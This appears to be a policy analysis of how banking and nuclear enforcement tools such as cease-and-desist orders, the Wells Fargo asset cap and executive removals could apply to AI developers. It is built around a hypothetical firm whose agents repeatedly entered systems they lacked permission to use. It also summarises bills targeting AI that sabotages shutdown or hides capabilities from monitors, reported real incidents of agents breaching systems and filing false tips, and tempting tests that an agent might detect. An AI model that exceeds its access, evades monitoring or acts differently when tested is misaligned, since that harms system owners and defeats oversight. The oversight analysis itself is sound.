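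Supervisors can also make a milder finding, called a matter requiring attention. This requires only that an examiner could reasonably expect material harm under foreseeable conditions, and the bank must then correct the problem. The two agencies believe they could have used this standard in 2022 against Silicon Valley Bank, which was badly exposed to rising interest rates and failed the following March. An AI law could likewise allow demands for correction on weaker evidence but require stronger evidence for a suspension.

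### Reasonable assurance

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may license a reactor only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety. It must also find that the applicant is technically qualified to run the plant. The applicant has to supply the assurance, so doubt counts against the applicant. The commission has refused to equate "reasonable assurance" with any numerical level of confidence, such as 95%, and treats it as a technical judgment based largely on whether the plant meets the commission's regulations.

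This still matters once the plant is running, because the NRC can suspend or revoke a license if it learns something that would have justified refusing it. Either a defect in the reactor or doubt about the operator is enough. The NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 because control room staff had been sleeping on duty, although no accident had happened.

The example firm would probably fail this test. After the chief executive's refusal, an official could reasonably doubt that this management would act on the next warning, even though the refusal does not make a catastrophe likely.

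But every other developer might fail too, because nobody can yet predict how a frontier model will behave in all the settings where customers use it. The NRC can ask for assurance because reactor operators have decades of data and detailed rules for providing it. An AI regulator with no such rules could refuse almost any developer, including one that had merely annoyed the government. That worry is realistic, given that a federal judge found in August that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

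A narrower version might avoid this by letting officials act only on doubt about whether the developer had met a few specific duties, such as investigating an incident and fixing its cause before continuing to sell the product. The example firm would still fail, but a careful rival could pass.

### What the AI bills require

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down an AI system after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

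- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

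The example firm's incidents do not reach the damage threshold, even when added together. It is harder to decide whether they amount to a loss of control. The agents entered systems they had no permission to use, but they may have been doing what a customer wanted. The firm would say that the agents pursued an intended goal by unintended means. The government could point out that the bill's examples of loss of control include a system that alters safety restrictions without authorization.

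The definition of loss of control has no minimum severity either. An agent that pursued a trivial wrong goal on one customer's laptop would meet it. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which limits the damage from an overly broad trigger, but officials would have wide discretion over which incidents to pursue.

The AI Kill Switch Act is also too narrow in one respect, because the Secretary could act only after an incident had occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in controlled conditions to find its flaws. Suppose the firm's safety team found in such a test that a new version of the agent could break into the controls of a power grid, and would do so if that helped it complete a task. The Secretary could not act on that finding, however convincing the test, because no covered incident would have occurred.

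The exclusion is reasonable because researchers deliberately provoke bad behavior to study it, and a developer that risked a shutdown whenever they succeeded would have an incentive to test less. The test itself therefore shouldn't be treated as an incident, but its results still matter when the developer plans to release the system anyway.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let officials act earlier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, including its development and internal use, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, the same scale that SB 53 uses. The incident must also involve certain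 behavior by the model, such as giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The example firm's incidents caused $10 million of damage each on average, a hundredth of the $1 billion threshold. But the finding concerns future damage, so past damage does not have to reach the threshold. Officials would need to explain how the same failure could cause a far larger loss, perhaps if the agent entered a payment network instead of a small company's server. They would also have to persuade a court that the risk was "material", which the bill does not define. The firm's agent qualifies if a one-in-a-thousand chance of $600 billion of damage is material.

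The word "imminent" may not restrict the Secretary much. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk is present as soon as it exists, even if the harm could be years away, so on a literal reading almost any catastrophic risk is imminent. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent". Congress could rule out this literal reading by requiring the harm itself to be near.

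California may create a similar power. On November 18, advisers to the state recommended that it be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Officials would need a credible reason to believe a threat was imminent. An internal memo or a convincing test could be enough, so the state could act on weaker evidence than the bank agencies' "likely" standard requires and without waiting for an incident. At the example firm, whether a threat counted as imminent would depend on its size. Three incidents in two months make a fourth within weeks quite likely, but nobody can say that a catastrophe is likely that soon.

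None of these proposals was law by late November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticized them for not specifying what evidence would justify an order. This criticism fits California's recommendation better than the two bills, which define their triggers at some length, though some of the definitions are poor.

### Two incidents from 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police system marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with others from its evaluations and internal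 use, and Fortune then reported it.

Neither incident did its developer much financial harm, so the new bank standard would not apply. Both also fall far below the damage threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. They look more like losses of control, since neither company wanted its system to do these things, but a company that was testing its model at the time could rely on the exclusion for testing. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which a model does not have if it can reach a real police website. But the bill does not require a controlled environment for "other structured testing", so the company might still avoid the order.

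Congress could fix this drafting mistake by limiting the bill's exclusion to events whose effects stay inside the test. The police received the same false tip whether or not Anthropic was running an evaluation.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an official would struggle to use a tip about spam as evidence of a risk of 50 deaths. The Medicare breach is better evidence, because an agent that can enter one government system may be able to enter a more dangerous one. But the official would need tests of the agent to show this, since one minor breach is not enough.

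The delays are the most worrying part. Australian officials did not hear the news for about three months, and the Philadelphia police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A regulator applying something like reasonable assurance would want to know whether the companies were watching what their agents did on other people's systems. Even so, a shutdown would have been excessive in either case. An order to improve monitoring and report faster would have addressed the weakness with much less disruption.

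### The cost of being wrong

Suppose officials suspend the example firm's agent for 30 days. At $40 million a day the firm loses $1.2 billion, and its customers lose, say, another $0.8 billion because work goes undone. If the agent might otherwise cause $100 billion of harm, the suspension is worth its cost when

reduction in probability × $100 billion > $2 billion,

which means that it must lower the probability of the harm by more than 2 percentage points.

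The required reduction shrinks as the harm grows, from 20 percentage points for $10 billion of harm to a third of a point for $600 billion. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold for property damage at $1 billion. For damage of exactly that amount, this suspension would cost more than it saved even if the damage were otherwise certain. Officials who applied the statutory minimum automatically could therefore do more harm than good, unless the suspension also saved lives.

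A shorter suspension needs less evidence. Three days would cost $200 million, so the suspension would only have to lower the probability of a $100 billion harm by 0.2 percentage points to justify the cost. Officials with a worrying but incomplete report could stop the agent for a few days, test it, and extend the suspension only if the results were bad.

This calculation depends on how much the suspension changes the probability of harm. If the agent has a 5% chance of causing the harm and the firm uses the month to remove half of that risk, the probability falls by 2.5 percentage points and the suspension is worthwhile. If the firm relaunches the same agent after the month, the suspension has mostly postponed the danger.

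The answer also depends on whose losses officials include. The earlier calculation, in which a ten-day suspension looked worthwhile, counted only the firm's lost earnings. Adding customers' losses at the same daily rate raises the cost to about $667 million, more than the $600 million of expected harm. But some customers would switch to a rival during the suspension, so part of the firm's loss would be the rival's gain. If the rival's agent was just as dangerous, some of the risk would move with those customers.

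These costs are at least possible to estimate, but the probability of the harm is much harder because the harm has never happened. A clean record proves little, even if the risk is the same every month. The firm would then need 149 months without a catastrophe, more than 12 years, before that record alone could rule out a monthly risk of 2% with 95% confidence (0.98 multiplied by itself 149 times is just under 0.05). Developers replace their models far more often than that, so much of the record would come from older models.

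Small incidents do not establish the probability of a disaster either. A $100 billion harm would be 10,000 times as large as the average incident at the example firm. Three small incidents are consistent with a fairly high probability, if a disaster requires only the same failure where it would do more damage, and with a probability near zero, if it requires several independent safeguards to fail at once. Testing the agent on copies of more sensitive systems would help to show which is right, so there is reason to gather that evidence before arguing about percentages.

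The people making the estimates also have a stake in the decision. The firm has the best data and earns $40 million for each day it can persuade officials to wait. Officials may lean toward acting, since the public would probably blame them more for a disaster than for lost sales. A law on AI will probably have to do without a numerical threshold, as the bank agencies did, and require officials to explain in writing which facts persuaded them.

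### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the facts that matter are inside the company, and incident reports are the easiest way to obtain them. *California SB 53* (2025) says timely reporting is essential for the government to respond to emerging risks. But it covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The example firm's agents damaged computers, so the firm probably would not have had to report any of the three incidents.

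The FRONTIER Act would drop the requirement of injury and give developers 72 hours to report. The AI Kill Switch Act would give them 15 days. Under both bills, the time limit starts when the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. A company that monitors its agents poorly would therefore meet the deadline even if it discovered the incident late.

Whistleblowers can reveal what an incident report would leave out, such as the chief executive's refusal. But they are an unreliable source because they come forward at unpredictable times, often know only part of the story and risk their careers. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A member of the example firm's safety team who was worried about $10 million incidents could not be sure of being protected.

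Auditors would provide information on a schedule. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would pay for a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety framework. The very largest, almost certainly including the example firm, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. This verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough, specifically whether each model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. It would have access to staff and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

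That is a large improvement on voluntary audits, but the developer would still choose and pay the verifier, and a verifier known for being strict might lose clients. The department could revoke the license of a verifier that approved inadequately controlled models, which would give verifiers a reason to be strict. But the bill would also protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe they failed to foresee.

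*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* goes further and proposes stationing federal examiners inside companies that develop the most advanced models, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while a company was still building a model. They would deal only with national security, but the proposed hazard levels include cyberattacks and loss of control, so their work could cover the agent's intrusions.

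Examiners would cost more than the alternatives, and the government would have to compete with developers to hire them. After years in a company's offices, they might also adopt the company's view. But an examiner at the example firm could have learned of the safety team's request within days and arranged a test of the agent before the next incident. Someone would still have to act on the examiner's findings. Bank examiners identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it failed, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

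## Ordering the firm to stop a practice

When a bank's managers will not fix a problem that examiners have found, the supervisor can order them to. The main formal tool is the cease-and-desist order, which works the same way whether the bank is financially healthy or close to failing. Section 1818 of title 12 of the U.S. Code authorizes ordinary orders in subsection (b) and temporary ones in subsection (c). A similar power over AI developers would let officials stop one practice while the rest of the business carried on.

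### From charges to a final order

A bank supervisor can issue an order over an unsafe or unsound practice, or over a violation of a law, a regulation or a written agreement with the agency. For a violation, it does not have to show that the bank is in danger, which would be useful with an AI developer. If Congress made it illegal to keep selling an agent after an intrusion without first finding the cause, officials could stop the example firm for breaking that rule without having to argue about the probability of a catastrophe.

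The supervisor first serves a notice of charges, which sets out the facts and a hearing date. Under the statute reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*, the hearing takes place 30 to 60 days later, unless the agency agrees to a party's request for another date. A bank that does not appear is treated as consenting to the order. At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a decision, and the agency's board makes the final decision. The order takes effect 30 days after the agency serves it, although the bank can ask a federal appeals court to intervene.

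The agency must prove its charges by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they are more likely true than not. The FDIC's *Formal and Informal Enforcement Actions Manual* (2022) warns staff that suspicion is not enough and lists the kinds of evidence they need, such as earlier requests to the board, directors' promises and the bank's own records. At the example firm, the safety team's request and the chief executive's refusal would fit this list.

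Officials can also act before misconduct occurs. In the manual's example, the same people own four banks and have misused three of them through self-dealing. The FDIC could ban loans and fees to those owners at all four, because it would have good reason to expect the same abuse at the fourth. By the same reasoning, an order against the example firm could cover other products built on the agent's underlying model.

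The procedure is slow, though. Even if the judge and the board decided on the day of the hearing, at least 60 days would pass between the notice and a binding order, or 90 if the hearing came at the end of its window. A contested case takes much longer. In 60 to 90 days, the example firm would earn another $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion from its agent. At the rate so far, the agent would also enter other people's systems three to five more times.

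### Consent orders

Most banks agree to a consent order, which means giving up their right to a hearing and an appeal. The order usually takes effect on the day the agency issues it. The bank is not allowed to deny the misconduct afterwards, although the FDIC sometimes lets it consent without admitting or denying the charges. The agency still needs evidence to support the order's terms.

A bank has good reasons to sign a consent order. A notice of charges is public, litigation is expensive, and the same examiners will oversee the bank afterwards whatever the judge decides. The supervisor gets a binding order much sooner, but it has to bargain over the terms, and no judge checks whether its legal theory was sound. A developer that no agency examines, and that can easily afford lawyers, would probably hold out for weaker terms.

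Even so, a consent order would have been better than the loose commitments that ended the suspension of Fable 5, because officials would have needed evidence to support the order's terms.

Supervisors have milder tools too. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enforcement Actions*, a bank and its supervisor can sign a written agreement, and a bank that breaks it may have to pay a penalty. Supervisors can also take informal actions, which the Federal Reserve does not publish and cannot enforce. They generally turn to formal action only after discussions and routine follow-up have failed.

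### Temporary orders

A temporary order under subsection (c) binds the bank as soon as the supervisor serves it, but the supervisor must also have served a notice of charges. The bank has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend the order. Unless the court does so, the order generally lasts until the proceedings end.

The supervisor must determine that, before the proceedings end, the practice is likely to make the bank insolvent, significantly dissipate its assets or earnings, weaken its condition or otherwise prejudice its depositors' interests. Harm to anyone else does not count. That makes sense in a law about deposit insurance, because the insurance fund and the depositors are the ones who lose if the bank collapses during the proceedings, while other victims can sue a bank that survives.

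These grounds would be almost useless against an AI developer. The example firm has no depositors, and a temporary order would cost it more in one day than paying for all three incidents. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin would not count as "likely", as under the 2026 rule on unsafe practices.

Congress would therefore have to write new grounds based on harm to the public. One ground could be that the practice creates a material risk of serious harm to people outside the firm before a hearing can finish. If intrusions occur at random at the rate so far, the chance of at least one more within 60 days is about 95% (1 − e⁻³, because the expected number is three). The firm could hardly dispute that another intrusion was likely. It would argue that $10 million of damage is not serious, and Congress could prevent that dispute by setting a dollar threshold in the statute.

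One existing ground would transfer well. If a bank's books are so incomplete that the supervisor cannot work out its financial condition or the purpose of an important transaction, the supervisor can halt the activity that caused the gaps until the records are accurate, without having to predict a loss. An AI supervisor could likewise halt an agent if the developer could not reconstruct what the agent had done on other people's computers. Officials would only have to show that the logs were missing, which is much easier than explaining why a model misbehaved. A developer could avoid such an order by keeping good logs, which investigators would want anyway.

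### What an order can require

Besides making a bank repair damage, the supervisor can use subsection (b) to limit the bank's growth or activities and to make it sell assets, cancel contracts or hire qualified staff, whom the supervisor may insist on approving. The supervisor can also require any other corrective action it considers appropriate.

Regulators can order a bank to pay compensation only if the practice unjustly enriched it or it showed reckless disregard for the law, a regulation or an earlier order. The example firm's chief executive was arguably reckless about safety, but that isn't disregard for the law if no law required a suspension. Officials would have to argue that the firm's earnings from the agent were unjust, which is difficult when most customers got what they paid for. An AI law could instead make the developer pay for any damage its systems cause without authorization.

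The FDIC's manual matches common problems with remedies. A bank with weak internal controls may have to correct specific weaknesses, hire a qualified operations officer and pay for an outside audit. For weak information security, the suggested terms include better access controls, closer oversight of outside suppliers, a staffing review and prompt board attention to audit exceptions. An official could copy much of this into an order about an AI agent that enters systems without permission.

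### The Wells Fargo asset cap

Wells Fargo was the third-largest bank in the United States, and comfortably solvent, when the Federal Reserve stopped it from growing. Between 2011 and 2015 it opened roughly 1.5 million accounts without customers' authorization, according to The WBK Firm's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank’s Growth*. Two federal agencies and the Los Angeles City Attorney fined it $185 million in September 2016, and Reuters' *Wells Fargo’s long road to lifting $1.95 trillion asset cap* (2025) adds that customers were to get $5 million. The fine came to about $123 per account, or about three days' profit for a bank earning around $22 billion a year.

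On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve issued a consent order that barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, which Orrick's *Federal Reserve blocks national bank’s growth* (2018) put at $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank could still take deposits and make loans. According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank had pursued growth without managing the risks, and this failure had kept serious problems from reaching the board of directors. Every director had to sign the order, and the bank announced that it would replace four of them.

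The bank had 60 days to submit plans for better oversight by its board and better control of compliance and operational risk. Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve’s Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* sets out the steps that followed. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had to approve the plans. After the bank carried them out, outside experts acceptable to the Reserve Bank would review the improvements by September 30, 2018. The cap on the bank's size would stay until officials were satisfied with that review. The experts would review the changes again once they had become part of the bank's ordinary business. Officials measured the bank's size as an average over two quarters, so a brief rise in deposits would not breach the cap.

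Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident it would satisfy the order. It expected the cap to reduce its profit that year by $300 million to $400 million, as the Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018) reported, and planned to make room for its core business by shrinking corporate deposits and trading assets. The expected loss was less than 2% of its annual profit, but the forecast covered only the first year, and a limit on growth costs more the longer it lasts. If the bank would otherwise have grown by 5% a year, it would have had about $2.74 trillion in assets after seven years. At a typical return of 1%, the missing $790 billion would have earned nearly $8 billion a year. The true cost was probably lower, because the bank could replace less profitable business with more profitable business under the cap, but it must have been far above the first estimate.

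The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, seven years and four months after imposing it. Wells Fargo (2025) announced a special award for its employees the same day. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order on March 5, 2026, after the second outside review, and noted that the work had taken nearly a decade.

The cap put pressure on Wells Fargo that the fine had not. Wieczner (2018), in *Janet Yellen's Last Act at the Federal Reserve*, called it a severe handicap in a competitive industry, and the bank's shares fell sharply as soon as the news came out. Delay cost the bank more with every year that its rivals grew and it could not. The cap was also easy to check, since a bank reports its assets every quarter, and officials did not have to catch each new abuse. Customers kept their accounts while the cap was in force.

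It is harder to tell how well the cap worked. The original timetable allowed eight months for the first review, so either the task was much larger than officials had thought or the bank was slow despite the cost. Michael Barr, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve for part of this time, credited focused managers, a strong board and strict supervision, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), though he was partly judging his own work. Strict supervision presumably includes the cap, but nobody can separate the cap's effect from that of the new managers. News reports and law firms called the restriction unprecedented, so there are no earlier cases to compare it with.

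Ordinary consent orders had not been enough. When the last order ended in 2026, Wells Fargo was under no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026). So it must have opened many of the unauthorized accounts while already under orders of some kind.

The cap also did not directly stop any harm. That was tolerable at Wells Fargo because the bank had already promised to end the sales practices and the remaining worry was weak management. But the example firm is still selling the agent that causes the damage. A cap on its growth would give it a reason to reform, but the agent would keep entering other people's systems in the meantime.

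### An order for the example firm

An order against the example firm should stop the intrusions first and then give the firm a reason to fix their cause. In outline, its terms could be:

- Within 24 hours, the firm blocks the agent from logging in to, changing or running code on any computer that the customer has not listed. The agent must have no means of switching off the block. It may still read files that a customer gives it and suggest steps for a person to carry out. The same limits apply to any other product built on the agent's model.
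- The firm tells the owners of the affected systems what happened, pays for the $30 million of damage and preserves every record of the three incidents.
- The head of safety may suspend a product without the chief executive's consent and reports directly to the board. The firm also hires a qualified head of incident response, whom the supervisor must approve.
- Outside testers whom the supervisor accepts examine the agent before the firm restores any permissions. The firm then restores them in stages, starting with a small group of customers.
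- Until the first outside review is complete, the firm releases no new agents and trains no model with more computing power than it used for its largest model so far. The limit on training ends after six months unless the supervisor makes a fresh finding.

The order leaves the product on sale in a weaker form because many customers may still find it useful. If the agent still earned half as much, the firm would lose $20 million a day instead of $40 million. But the agents have already exceeded their permissions, so officials should not take the firm's word that the block works. If the firm cannot show that it works within a few days, the supervisor should suspend the whole product.

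Testing is hard because the failures are rare. If the agent carries out a million tasks a day, three incidents in two months amount to one in 20 million tasks. Testers who chose ordinary tasks at random would need about 60 million runs without an intrusion to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was lower. They would do better to set up tasks that tempt the agent, for example by leaving a password for a neighboring system where the agent will find it and making the assignment easier to finish with that password. If the agent never uses the password in several thousand varied attempts, that is some evidence of restraint. The evidence is weaker if the agent can tell it is being tested, which is one reason to restore permissions gradually.

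Gradual release has a recent precedent, although it involved a new model rather than a faulty one. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, about two weeks after the limited release that the government had requested (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Repairing an agent and testing the repair would probably take longer.

The limits on new agents and training serve the same purpose as the asset cap on Wells Fargo. Without them, the chief executive could accept the loss of the agent, move its engineers to the next model and leave the safety team as weak as before. A cap on training would also hurt the firm far sooner than the asset cap hurt Wells Fargo. If rivals quadrupled the computing power of their largest training runs every year, a firm whose runs stayed the same size would have a quarter of their scale after one year and less than one ten-thousandth after seven, when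 it would no longer be a frontier developer. Months of such a cap might create as much pressure as years of the one on Wells Fargo, so the order keeps it short.

That severity is also an objection to the cap. Three intrusions costing $10 million each are weak evidence of the dangers of a larger model that the firm has not yet trained and that might even be easier to control. Capping computing power limits capability only imperfectly, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. The firm could also try to evade the cap by renting computers through another company or by improving an existing model in many small steps, so the order would have to count all of that computing power together. If officials had to give up one of the two limits, they should give up the one on training, because the ban on new agents is much more closely connected to the harm and anyone can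 see whether the firm is obeying it.

### Missing standards and missing information

Bank supervisors know roughly what a sound bank looks like. The FDIC can order a bank that is short of capital to restore a particular ratio to a particular percentage. No official can yet name a comparable figure for a safe AI agent. California's SB 53 mostly leaves developers to write their own safety frameworks, so two firms can each follow their own framework and behave quite differently. According to the Governor of California, advisers to the state recommended in November 2026 that it set baseline standards for every AI company and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

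The gap is narrower for some kinds of conduct than for others. Security engineers have long accepted that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. An agent that can reach systems its customer never mentioned breaks that rule, and a supervisor can order the firm to limit the agent's access without knowing why the model reached those systems. Experts agree much less about how to recognize a model that hides its abilities, or about how much evidence should allay the suspicion. An order about hidden abilities would rest on the judgment of a few experts, and the firm would probably employ others who disagreed.

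Officials would also know much less than the people they were supervising. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, found in 2025 that developers were not open enough about how they reduce risks or the results of their internal safety tests, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. A supervisor in that position could easily order the wrong fix, such as a filter that blocks the last attack but leaves in place the weakness that made it possible.

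In its Wells Fargo order, the Federal Reserve made the bank propose its own new controls, reserved the right to reject the proposal and required outsiders to check the results. A supervisor of AI developers could do the same, specifying what the agent must no longer do and letting the firm decide how to stop it. The firm would still have an advantage in writing the plan, because it could choose problems it already knew how to solve. The outside testers would need full access to the model and the incident records, and the freedom to look for failures that the plan did not mention.

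California is trying to create a supply of such outsiders. Governor Newsom has signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess the safety of AI systems, and another that creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the assessment law as the first of its kind in the nation. If these organizations prove competent, a supervisor could use them instead of hiring a large technical staff before issuing its first order.

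### California's corrective-action orders

The recommendations to California also include corrective-action orders, which would require a developer to fix a problem. The developer could contest an order before it took effect, as a bank can with an ordinary bank order. This protects a firm from an official who has misunderstood the technology or wants to punish a critic. It also suits problems such as poor record-keeping, where a few months' delay does limited damage.

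The example firm's agent earns $40 million a day, so a challenge that delayed the order for 90 days would be worth $3.6 billion to the firm, even if the firm was certain to lose. Its lawyers would cost a tiny fraction of that. The state could require a decision within, for example, 30 days, but the agent would still earn $1.2 billion in that time.

These orders and the emergency shutdown power that the advisers also recommended might leave a gap. Repeated intrusions costing $10 million each are too serious to continue through months of argument, yet a court might not consider them an emergency. In bank law, the temporary order fills this gap by stopping a particular practice at once while the hearing on the charges goes ahead. California could add a similar order on grounds of harm to the public.

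The state may also gain its own power to limit growth. The advisers recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A proposed ballot initiative would go further. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, it would have a state commission review developers' notices of planned increases in AI capability and, in limited circumstances, delay those increases. The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's growth only after years of misconduct, whereas this commission could hold back a developer that had not yet done anything wrong. It would have to judge whether the next model was likely to be dangerous using only the developer's own plans.

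## Removing the people in charge

An order can restrict the example firm's agent but leave the chief executive who refused to suspend it in charge of the next product. Besides restricting a bank's practices, regulators can use section 1818(e) of title 12 of the U.S. Code to remove a person from the bank and bar them from the industry, even if the bank is thriving.

### What a bank regulator must prove

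The regulator has to establish misconduct, effect and culpability. The statute, as the Federal Reserve reproduces it, allows several ways to prove each:

- Misconduct: the person broke a law or a final order, took part in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a fiduciary duty.
- Effect: as a result, the bank has lost money or probably will, its depositors' interests have suffered or could suffer, or the person has gained something.
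- Culpability: the person was dishonest, or showed willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety or soundness.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, said in 2014 that one ground under each heading is enough, as long as the misconduct created a "reasonably foreseeable" risk to the bank.

Culpability is usually the hardest to prove. The law professor Lin (2023) told senators in *Written Testimony of Da Lin* that failed oversight is seldom deliberate, and that shared decision-making at large banks often keeps the people at the top from knowing the details. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) collected the courts' definitions of disregard in its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) on a Wells Fargo risk officer. Disregard is willful if someone deliberately exposes the bank to abnormal risk, contrary to prudent practice. It is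 continuing if the person acts over a period of time with "heedless indifference" to the consequences. Knowing about a clearly imprudent practice and failing to correct it can qualify.

A banker who loses a removal case may not work in any capacity at any federally insured bank or credit union. The ban has no end date, but the agency that issued it and the new employer's regulator can jointly grant an exception. People in the industry call it the "death penalty", according to Bank Director.

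### Suspension before the hearing

The timetable is the same as for a cease-and-desist order, so removing a banker without their consent takes at least 60 days. A contested case can last far longer. The FDIC began a case against the former head of a Michigan bank in 2013 and reimposed the ban in April 2026, after the Supreme Court sent the case back (Orrick, *FDIC reaffirms prohibition order and penalty for former bank executive*, 2026).

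To avoid the wait, the agency can suspend the banker as soon as it serves the notice, if it determines that suspension is necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. The banker then has ten days to ask a federal court for a stay. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed the FDIC to suspend an indicted banker before giving him a hearing.

The agency still has to justify removing someone immediately. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *[Anonymous] v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1985), Judge Harold Greene blocked the FDIC's suspension of a banker. The FDIC had found problem loans in March but did not suspend the banker until August, which made its claim of urgency hard to believe. It also had not explained why the banker had to go at once or why a lesser measure, such as a cease-and-desist order, would not be enough. Greene also ruled that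 the FDIC could not suspend someone from every bank in the country, but Congress allowed industry-wide bans four years later.

A court could ask an AI regulator the same questions. If officials can restrict the example firm's agent within a day, they will struggle to show that the chief executive must also leave that day. Suspending the chief executive would not switch off the agent, and a stand-in might well keep selling a product that earns $40 million a day. An immediate suspension makes more sense when an executive is likely to destroy records, punish the safety team or defy an order about the product.

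### Stumpf and Tolstedt

The best-known bans followed the unauthorized accounts at Wells Fargo. On January 23, 2020, the OCC (2020) announced that John Stumpf, the former chairman and chief executive, had accepted a ban and a $17.5 million penalty. It also filed charges against five other former executives, including Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank. Tolstedt settled on March 15, 2023, accepting a ban and a $17 million penalty (OCC, 2023). She also pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, and a judge sentenced her to six months of home confinement and three years' probation, Banking Dive reported.

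The OCC dated the misconduct from 2002 to October 2016. Stumpf's ban came about 18 years after the misconduct began and more than three years after it ended. Tolstedt's came more than three years after Stumpf's. Both had already left the bank, so neither ban removed them from a job. The Federal Reserve's asset cap had been in force for nearly two years when Stumpf settled.

Three executives fought the charges: two auditors and Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail bank's risk officer. After a 38-day hearing and three more years of review, the OCC (2025) ruled against all three in January 2025. It banned Russ Anderson from banking and fined her $10 million. Within months it settled with the auditors for $150,000 in total, down from the $8.5 million it had ordered. It then dropped Russ Anderson's fine and ban shortly before an appeals court was due to hear her case. She may work at a bank again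 if she shows its president or chief executive a copy of her settlement.

American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* quoted the retired judge who heard the cases as speculating that the agency expected to lose on appeal. Russ Anderson has always denied the allegations, and the settlement does not show who was right. The OCC still collected more than $43 million in total from the executives, and the bans on Stumpf and Tolstedt stand.

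Defending the three Wells Fargo executives may have cost more than $100 million, and the bank's insurance paid the lawyers. The example firm takes in that much in a day, so its chief executive could afford to contest a removal for years. A founder could too, even if he or she had to pay the lawyers personally.

### How often regulators remove anyone

*The Banker Removal Power* (Lin and Menand, 2022) reports that the Federal Reserve completed 289 removal actions between 1980 and 2019, about seven a year, in a workforce that recently averaged 2.77 million people. The paper also looks more closely at 187 orders from 1989 to 2019, leaving out foreign banks. Of these, 92.5% were against people who no longer worked in banking, and only seven permanently removed someone still at a bank, most recently in 2001.

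Nearly two-thirds of the cases involved banks with less than $10 billion in assets. The share from the largest banks rose after 2008, but mainly because of lending violations by Wells Fargo employees. Most of the people in the cases were tellers, loan officers and other lower-level staff, often accused of taking money. Only three cases involved poor oversight or reckless management, and two of those concerned supervisors of the same rogue trader.

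Other agencies use the power more. Between 2008 and September 2013, the FDIC issued 86 removal orders against people connected with failed banks, while the Federal Reserve issued four. The number of formal orders also understates the pressure on executives, since many resign once they learn of an investigation and regulators can push others out privately. The OCC reportedly forced out two Wells Fargo executives in 2018 by sending them individual rebukes. An AI regulator that lacked a bank supervisor's constant contact with firms and power over their licenses would have less success with a private rebuke, especially if the executive controlled the board.

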